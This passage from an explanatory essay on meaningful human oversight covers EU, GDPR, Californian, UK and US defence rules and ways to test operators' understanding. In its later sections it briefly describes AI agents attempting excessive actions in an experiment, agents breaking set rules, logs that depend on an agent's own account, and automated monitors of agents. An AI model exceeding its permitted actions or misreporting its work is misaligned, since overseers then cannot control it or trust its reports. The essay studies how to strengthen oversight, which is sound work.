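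Most of these rules concern decisions about individuals or the use of weapons, so they do not cover the payments operator. A better example here is an employer whose software screens job applications. Every afternoon the software recommends rejecting 50 people, and a recruiter approves all 50 rejections based on a one-page summary. The summary contains the number of rejections for each job and a statement that none of these applicants met the requirements. The recruiter can open any application and reverse any rejection, but rarely does.

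### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its main oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The system has to reach its users in a form that enables its overseers to do five things:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this involves |
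|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Understanding |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Understanding |
| Interpret its output correctly | Understanding |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure | Power |

The article therefore emphasizes understanding more than the power to intervene. But it only requires the system to enable understanding, "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not require any particular overseer to achieve it. If the software comes with a clear description of the applicants it tends to misjudge, its developer has probably done much of what the article requires, even if the recruiter never reads it.

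The article mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in a statute. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and experiments have found that instructions do not prevent it. The recruiter could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve 50 mistaken rejections the same day.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that an operator actually understand something, because competence is a quality of the person. The Act does not specify how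 much competence is necessary.

Under this division, the provider knows the software's weaknesses but has never met the recruiter, whose employer may know little about the software. If the provider specified that a person should read every rejected application, the employer would have to comply, but Article 26 lets it decide how to organise its staff to do so. The employer could give the job to one already overworked recruiter, though it might then struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

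Evidence of compliance is likely to be weak. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy profession's trade body, IAPP, says that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority, and a training record who attended a course. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and those might show when the recruiter approved the rejections. But none of these records would show whether the recruiter could have explained one of the rejections.

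The Act's strictest rule on human involvement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This duty applies to each identification, which rules out summary approval. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

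### Later dates and a weaker duty to train

For software that screens job applicants, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

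The amendments do affect which systems those articles cover. The duties apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore buy screening software in November 2027 and use it for years without being subject to the oversight rules, as long as the design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

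A separate rule on "AI literacy" already applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, quotes the Act's definition, which begins with "skills, knowledge and understanding". Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Under the new text, in force since July 2026, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

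The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies, which is a fair concern because the rule covers every shop that uses a chatbot. The rule also covers the recruiter, whose employer can comply by offering a suitable course even if the recruiter learns nothing from it. Until December 2027, this is the Act's main rule on what the recruiter should know.

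### Does the Act put the overseer on the loop?

Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the sense of Article 14 is a task for a human on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. A recruiter who must approve each rejection is in the loop, however routine the approval has become, but clicking "approve" without real judgement does not make the recruiter an overseer. A colleague who doesn't have to approve the rejections, but watches them and knows when to step in, could qualify as an overseer.

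The Act only partly fits this account. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that recommend decisions for people to take, and the two-person rule for biometric matches puts people in the loop. Baum and Laux allow for this by letting one person hold both roles. But they warn that someone whose action keeps a process running may lack the distance to criticise it. For example, a recruiter who has to process 50 rejections by the end of the day is badly placed to question whether the software should be making them.

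As a remedy, they propose dividing oversight among several people. One would watch individual decisions, another look for patterns across them, and a third check compliance with the law. They also propose showing operators where their own judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, so their account is more useful for designing oversight than for predicting what a court would accept.

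Baum and Laux also identify a kind of understanding that could defeat the purpose of oversight. A clinician who works with an intensive-care warning system for long enough may come to judge danger in patients by the system's criteria. The clinician may then interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 requires, and still miss whatever the system fails to detect. They argue that effective oversight needs an assessment that is at least partly independent of the system.

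### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

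The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory human check could satisfy it, and conclude that well-run oversight under the AI Act might protect people better. Data protection authorities have interpreted the article more strictly. Their guidelines, revised in 2018, call for meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

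In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a nominal human decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the court had ruled otherwise, there might have been nobody answerable for how the score was calculated, because the agency would have said that it decided nothing and the lender would have been unable to explain a calculation it had not made.

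The ruling focuses more on the score's influence on the result than on the person's place in the process. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority instead of formal authority. Influence can also be supported by evidence, and according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

A high rate of agreement is not conclusive here, just as a high approval rate is not conclusive for permission prompts. The Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also did not need to decide what happens when one organisation both runs the software and employs the person who signs, as the recruiter's employer does. Its reasoning extends naturally to that case, though, because the recruiter has almost nothing to go on except the software's conclusion.

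### Official guidance on heavy reliance

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a similar approach as good management. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, proposes a presumption of automation. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone and oversee it accordingly. The employer would then have to stop counting the recruiter's signature as a safeguard and ask what else would catch a wrongful rejection.

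Under this guidance, oversight is "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. An attentive overseer who never improves anything would fail both tests. That seems too harsh when a system is so accurate that there is little to correct, but it does prevent organisations from counting an overseer's mere presence as success.

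The EDPS is also more specific than the AI Act about what operators should learn:

- how the system works in general, and what it can and cannot do
- examples of its failures, and how to respond to the common ones
- how to approve or reject its output and regain control of a decision
- what the oversight is for, including which kind of error does more harm
- how to recognise a good decision when there is no single right answer

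The recruiter could know all this without knowing anything about the 50 people on the page, so the guidance also asks organisations to provide time for review and access to the relevant information.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, which would have satisfied a rule that required only the power to intervene. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

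Article 14 expects overseers to interpret output with the help of available tools, but a system's explanations may not give them the understanding they lack. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians received computer recommendations for choosing antidepressants. They chose treatments significantly less accurately when a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

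Well-informed operators may also use their understanding for the wrong purpose. The EDPS also describes experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The competence that Article 26 requires would not stop a recruiter who understands that the software disfavours older applicants from approving its rejections because the managers seem to like the results.

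### Defining human involvement in California and the UK

California's privacy regulator includes understanding in its definition of human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, housing and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

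A business has to satisfy all of these conditions, which cover understanding, effort and power. The recruiter has the authority and may know how to interpret the software's scores, but does not analyse them or look at the applications, so the rejections would count as automated.

California's rules on automated decisions don't require the operator to understand the system, but a business can stay outside those rules only if its reviewer does. A business without a qualified reviewer can still use automated decisions, but it has to tell people about the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. This may be more honest than a nominal review, because job applicants at least learn that software is deciding.

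The UK has a looser test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. As in California, an automated decision is often lawful but carries duties, such as letting the person affected contest it and obtain human intervention.

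The two tests could give different results for a conscientious reviewer who misunderstands the software. Suppose another recruiter reads every application carefully but believes that a score of 70 means a 70% chance of succeeding in the job, when it means that the applicant scored higher than 70% of the others. In California this recruiter would not count as involved, because they do not know how to interpret the output. In the UK the careful reading might be enough, since the Act does not make interpretation a separate condition. The UK test therefore allows for a reviewer who contributes a great deal in other ways, but California's gives a regulator a definite question to ask the reviewer.

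### Judgement before a weapon is active

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a human in the loop for every use of these weapons, although many people believe US policy does. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system includes weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action.

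The judgement can therefore come before an engagement. For example, a commander might switch on a ship's missile defences for six hours, in a particular area and against a particular kind of threat. That decision covers every engagement in those six hours, so it works like a standing rule. The "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and the directive did not define it further.

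The directive set stricter requirements for what operators know than for the moment when they approve an action. It called for training to ensure that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy action against it. It also required an interface that trained operators could readily understand. Senior officials had to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which gave the department a chance to ask for evidence.

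This approach makes sense when a missile leaves no time for individual approval. It is also demanding, because the commander must foresee situations instead of examining them. If a civilian aircraft strays into the area in the fourth hour, the commander's judgement protects it only if the commander anticipated such an aircraft and set the limits accordingly, or if someone is watching and can intervene in time.

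### AI agents

No comparable laws or official rules yet govern most AI agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a May meeting on AI safety research, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets research priorities and is not a policy document. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

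Three of the ten are interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Separating them is sensible because an agent can stop on command without leaving a record that anyone can follow. The stop button in Article 14 would let an operator interrupt the agent, but would not help them decide whether to do so.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". An operator in that position has to understand both the agent and the AI overseeing it. If one model summarises an agent's work and another approves the summary, the operator needs to know where the agent tends to fail and which of those failures the two models would miss.

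When an agent makes too many decisions for a person to approve each one separately, a person can review them in batches. Baum and Laux regard this as live oversight with a delay if the system holds each batch until somebody has reviewed it, because the reviewer can still change every decision, unlike someone reading logs afterwards. However, holding the batch does not ensure that the reviewer understands the decisions.

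### Would the recruiter's approval comply?

The answer varies with the rule, and in several cases with facts about the recruiter that the approval itself does not reveal:

| Rule | Does approving 50 rejections from one page satisfy it? | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, literacy | Yes, if the employer supports suitable training | The employer's measures, not the recruiter's knowledge |
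| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly | Whether the software enables the recruiter to understand, interpret and override it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Doubtful | Whether the recruiter has the necessary competence and support, and follows the provider's instructions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Arguably on its wording, but probably not after SCHUFA | How strongly the rejections depend on the software |
| California's definition of human involvement | No | The recruiter does not analyse the output with other relevant information |
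| UK test of meaningful involvement | Probably not | How much the recruiter contributes to each decision |

Under the GDPR and the California and UK rules, failing the test means the decision counts as automated, so the related duties or restrictions apply. It does not automatically make the rejection unlawful. Under the weapons directive, which would not apply to a recruiter, one approval can cover many later actions if the person who gives it understands the system and its limits well enough beforehand.

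Summary approval most easily meets rules about the software or the employer's training programme, and least easily meets rules about what the reviewer does with each case. To meet California's definition, an employer could have the recruiter read each application alongside the software's score. At three minutes each, 50 applications would take two and a half hours. No rule in the table sets a minimum time, so an employer could allow 20 seconds per application and argue that this was enough.

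A regulator would find it hard to settle that argument from the records, because the log would contain the same 50 approvals and the training certificate would be the same whether or not the recruiter understood the rejections. To find out, someone would have to choose a few rejections and ask the recruiter why those applicants did not get the job.

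## How can an organisation test and protect its operators' understanding?

An employer can ask a recruiter to explain a few rejections without waiting for a regulator to do so. Approval rates and review times are easier to collect because the software already records them, but they don't measure what an operator understands.

### Why approval rates and review times mislead

If a payments operator's approval rate rises from 99% to 99.5%, the software may have halved its errors, or the operator may have started missing half of them. A rate close to 100% could likewise result from excellent software or from an operator who approves every payment without checking it.

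Review times are also hard to interpret on their own, since an operator may approve quickly because they know the supplier well, or slowly because they were on the phone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking at combinations, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, or that fail to rise when the agent's work gets more complicated. Another warning sign is an operator who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns are better reasons to investigate, though some could also appear because an operator has become more skilled.

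The paper also acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, an operator who knows the company expects 25 seconds per payment can wait 25 seconds without reviewing the payment.

### Confident programmers and silent defects

Operators' own confidence is no more reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automated checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

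The study distinguishes three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they did to check it, such as reading the code or running an example. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their behaviour was almost as misleading, since they nearly always did some extra checking:

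| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants had output that showed the defect in front of them but did not realise what it meant.

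People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The longer time includes the work of fixing the code, which makes it a weaker signal for an employer. Dissanayake and colleagues also compared each person's two silent-defect tasks and found that neither eye movements nor heart or breathing measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. These results give little reason to buy eye trackers for the payments office, although averages over a whole task could hide brief lapses.

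One self-report was somewhat informative. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly on the task they got right. Asking operators whether they checked more carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better aimed. Practice may account for some of the gain, but the result is still a reason for employers to show operators what they missed. A visible failure, by contrast, seemed to have a short effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

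The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

### Freezing the task, planting errors and asking for explanations

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what an operator knows in the middle of a task. The experimenter stops a simulation, hides the displays and asks questions with right and wrong answers. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, the researchers froze a flight simulator six times. Participants turned away from the instruments and answered 38 questions in all, covering perception, comprehension and projection.

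*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 ways of measuring situation awareness. Most had little evidence behind them. SAGAT had the most evidence of validity, but it also had usability problems. An obvious one is that it pauses the task to question the operator, which is impossible in real traffic. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative called SPAM, in which the operator answers questions while the task continues.

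Office work is easier to interrupt. In the military exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on staff members' screens twice a day, and the exercise resumed once they had answered. A payments company could similarly blank an operator's screen at random moments and ask which supplier the payment was for, whether its account number matched the invoice, and whether the bank could recover the money if the numbers differed.

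An operator who approves batches from summaries would fail this quiz however hard they concentrated, because the summaries give the batch total but no account numbers. The company should change the summaries before it retrains the operator.

SAGAT shows what an operator knows at one moment, but not whether they would catch a mistake. To test that, the company can plant known errors among the real cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these "canaries" and suggests that an operator who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The payment system must hold back every planted payment, even if the operator approves it. The company also has to count the good payments that the operator refuses, because someone who refused everything would catch every planted error.

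Planting only a few errors reveals very little about an operator's detection rate. An operator who catches three out of five could have a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Catching 120 out of 200 narrows the range to 53–67%. But planting that many makes errors more common, and people search better when errors are common. This improves the operator's work, but the test can overstate their usual detection rate because they might do worse on a day without planted errors. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

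Asking operators to explain a case can show how far their understanding goes. A manager could take an old invoice, hide the software's recommendation, and ask the operator what they would do, what the software would recommend, and what change to the invoice would alter that recommendation. An operator who predicts that the software will pay the same bill twice if it arrives under two numbers knows one of its weaknesses. The manager has to know the right answers independently, or they may mistake a fluent guess for knowledge.

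### How much understanding is enough?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an organisation should define the least an operator must understand before it relies on their oversight. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and divide it into three abilities:

- verification, which means finding unsupported steps and contradictions in the system's output
- reconstruction, which means rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure when the system fails
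- boundary awareness, which means recognising when a case should not go ahead and somebody else needs to look at it

Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. Operators also do not need full manual skill. A programmer need not remember syntax, and a doctor may use AI to help with a diagnosis but must be able to spot a contradiction in that diagnosis. Lin and colleagues want organisations to test these abilities without AI assistance, for example by asking a programmer to diagnose a planted bug or a doctor to review a chart with errors inserted.

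If operators don't understand the system well enough, the organisation can redesign how they work with it, change their role by adding a second reviewer or limiting what the system may do, or give responsibility to someone who can exercise it. This is the most practical part of the proposal because it rules out leaving an unqualified person formally responsible.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse abruptly once understanding drops below the threshold. They offer no measurements of such a collapse and don't say where the threshold lies in any particular job. A gradual decline seems just as plausible. An organisation can still set a pass mark, as a driving test does, without assuming that operators just below it are incapable of oversight.

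### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for companies that develop AI. Independent auditors select a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. They study it before telling the people responsible, then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes that resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

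Staff need a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves, and the process that led to both. They need to be quite familiar with the findings and the analysis of results. They need only a limited understanding of why a model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. For each important aspect, somebody on the team must be able to answer questions, but no one person has to know everything.

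Auditors can pass the team, pass it with conditions or fail it. If the team fails, the company must stop work on the contribution and pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. The results must not affect anyone's performance review, because that would encourage people to bluff.

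The auditors need to check only a sample, because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Finding a failure 99% of the time takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Even 22 passes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 13%.

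The procedure has not been tried yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding auditor training and access setup. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was not sensitive enough to detect them. The company could plant an error here too, by sending in a team that had only skimmed the work and checking whether the auditors fail that team.

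Their case for audits rests partly on a decline in review comments on public code. By the second quarter of 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with detectable AI involvement as they had on code in early 2024. For changes without detectable AI involvement, the figure was 46%. Humans still reviewed about 80% of those changes, as before, but wrote less per line. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, humans reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes, down from about half.

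These figures do not show that reviewers worked less. Regular contributors' median code output rose by 183% over the same period. If reviewers write 46% as many comments per line on 2.83 times as many lines, they write about 30% more comments in total. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups, but the data are as consistent with overstretched reviewers as with lazy ones. Comment counts also don't measure what anyone understood, and developers at the leading companies may review private code quite differently.

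### Asking less often, and deciding in advance

Besides testing operators' understanding, an organisation has to give them the time and a reason to think. The simplest way is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or high-stakes, and let the rest go through. Operators can then save their attention for the requests that matter most, and developers say they look harder at requests to delete files. The evidence that fewer requests lead to better decisions is weaker, since it comes mainly from a simulation.

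The risk of requiring approval for only some actions depends on how well the organisation chooses them. If a payments company required approval only for payments above £5,000, it might pay a £400 invoice with a stranger's account number without review. Reversibility is the better criterion here. A known supplier who is overpaid can return the difference or credit it to the next bill, but a thief will not, so a new account number matters more than a large amount.

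For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for those actions, and it protects the user only if they are watching.

Another way to ask less often is to let people set rules beforehand, as one group did in Yan's experiment of August 2026. The 35 people in that group each set one rule for spending money, one for sending or publishing information, one for deleting things and one for reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". The assistant attempted seven excessive actions with each person, or 245 in total:

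| Rule covering the excessive action | Attempted | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |

People therefore blocked 97 of the 245 excessive actions (40%), compared with 60% among those who had to approve every action. Choosing "Ask" only postpones the decision, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Some people later approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

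Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but it saved little time overall because people also had to write the rules. People who set rules took 129 seconds in total, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved each action, and that difference could be due to chance.

The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required. A "never" rule for private information would not have caused this problem, because the day's tasks did not require the assistant to read any. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information and only ten chose "never". They could not have known what the tasks would require, and narrower categories might have made them more willing to commit to a firm rule.

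Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules, which weakens the comparison. But among those recruited earlier, when assignment was fully random, the gap in blocking was slightly larger. The experiment does not explain why people approved an action more often after choosing to be asked about it.

### Judging first and keeping in practice

An operator who decides before seeing the recommendation cannot anchor on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click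 to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the designs that forced them to think and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs thus recovered somewhat less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice. The three designs did about equally well, so making people stop and think may matter more than how the system does it. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people with forcing designs did no better than people who saw the suggestion at once.

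Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI-assisted writing, where too much friction can harm performance. For the physicians listening to heart sounds, judging first gave no apparent protection. Judging first is a modest remedy for automation bias, and an organisation should test it on its own staff before relying on it.

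Recording the operator's first verdicts is also useful even if it changes no decisions, because they show the operator's unaided judgement. If these verdicts get worse over a year, the operator is losing skill. If they stay accurate while the final answers get worse, the operator still has the skill but is deferring to the software.

Regular manual practice is meant to preserve that skill. Lin and colleagues regard the capacity for oversight as perishable and recommend drills without AI, while *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating operators between assisted and unassisted versions of the same job. The evidence is indirect: the Norwegian endoscopists who went back to working without AI showed no significant lasting loss of skill, which suggests that practice helps but doesn't show how much is enough. Practice also has to include rare cases. An operator who checks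 100 ordinary invoices by hand will see one bad payment on average, and probably not the kind that matters most, so the practice set should contain more errors than real work does.

A session of working by hand takes time, because a machine would do the same work faster. Managers under pressure will be tempted to cancel it, particularly if the software has been working well.

### Automated reviewers and work before and after the action

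A second automated system can read everything and does not get tired. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But a good detector does not help much if people approve the doubtful cases it refers to them. In Yan's experiment, the model that screened the assistant's actions referred every excessive one to a person, and people approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped every excessive action, but also three actions that the user needed. Telling people why the model had referred an action might have been a better compromise.

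Yan also built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. An automated reviewer is therefore another system whose weaknesses somebody has to know, and operators learn from its successes only if they look at what it caught.

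Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that people put most of their effort into oversight before and after an agent acts. In their example, an agent handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. The leader writes down in advance the rules, constraints and values that the agent must respect, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards the leader inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the instructions. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect the leader's commitments to particular people.

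Baum and colleagues trace this to Sheridan's account of a supervisor's job as planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring, so effort should go into planning, teaching and learning. The approach can fail if the person writes a bad rule, the system mistranslates a good one, the agent breaks the rule, or the person overlooks the breach in the logs. Whoever sets the rules must answer for harm even when they are not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions.

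The argument is philosophical, and Yan's results cast doubt on its first step, because most people in that study avoided making firm decisions in advance. Inspection afterwards also cannot protect the first person harmed by a bad rule. Inspection works best where a single mistake is tolerable but repeating it is not, and where the logs do not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

### Dividing the operator's day

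The payments operator has seven hours. Suppose the company lets ordinary payments go out automatically and holds those with a new or changed account number, an unusually large amount or a close resemblance to an earlier invoice. This rule holds 60 of the day's 1,000 payments, and they include six of the ten bad ones. Suppose also that with three minutes and the original documents, the operator recognises 80% of the errors they examine. The day could then look like this:

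| Work | Payments | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of held payments | 60 | 3 hours | Stops about five of the six bad ones |
| Random checks on the other 940, before release | 40 | 2 hours | Stops about one bad payment every seven days |
| Planted errors, mixed in with both | 10 | 30 minutes | Measures how many errors the operator catches |
| Old invoices, judged without the software's verdict | 20 | 1 hour | Keeps the operator in practice |
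| Telephone calls and changes to the rule | – | 30 minutes | Settles doubtful cases |

The two hours of random checks are the only part of the operator's day that can show which bad payments the rule fails to hold. In 20 working days the operator checks 800 payments this way and should find two or three bad ones, each of which may suggest a change to the rule. The planted errors replace the assumed 80% with a measured figure, accurate to about six percentage points after a month. They also raise the share of errors in what the operator reviews from 1% to about 15%, so errors are no longer so rare that the operator overlooks them.

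Under these assumptions, the operator stops about five of the ten bad payments each day. Spending 25 seconds on every payment would stop more if the operator could catch over half the errors at that speed. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that rate, though people in Yan's easier task exceeded it. The company can find out which arrangement stops more bad payments by planting errors under each for a month.

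About 100 bad payments a month would still go out. Most would be errors in ordinary payments that the rule does not hold back and the random checks miss. Even if the random checks found nothing for a month, there could still be about four such errors a day. Review would not catch a false invoice for goods that never arrived if the order, the invoice and the account number all agreed, because the operator cannot see from the screen whether the goods are in the warehouse. The planted errors also cannot show how well the operator would detect a kind of fraud that nobody at the company has thought of.

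The rule can also fail. If a software update stops it from recognising changed account numbers, the operator will just have fewer payments to review. The company should track how many payments the rule holds and treat a sudden fall from 60 to 15 as a reason to stop the run.
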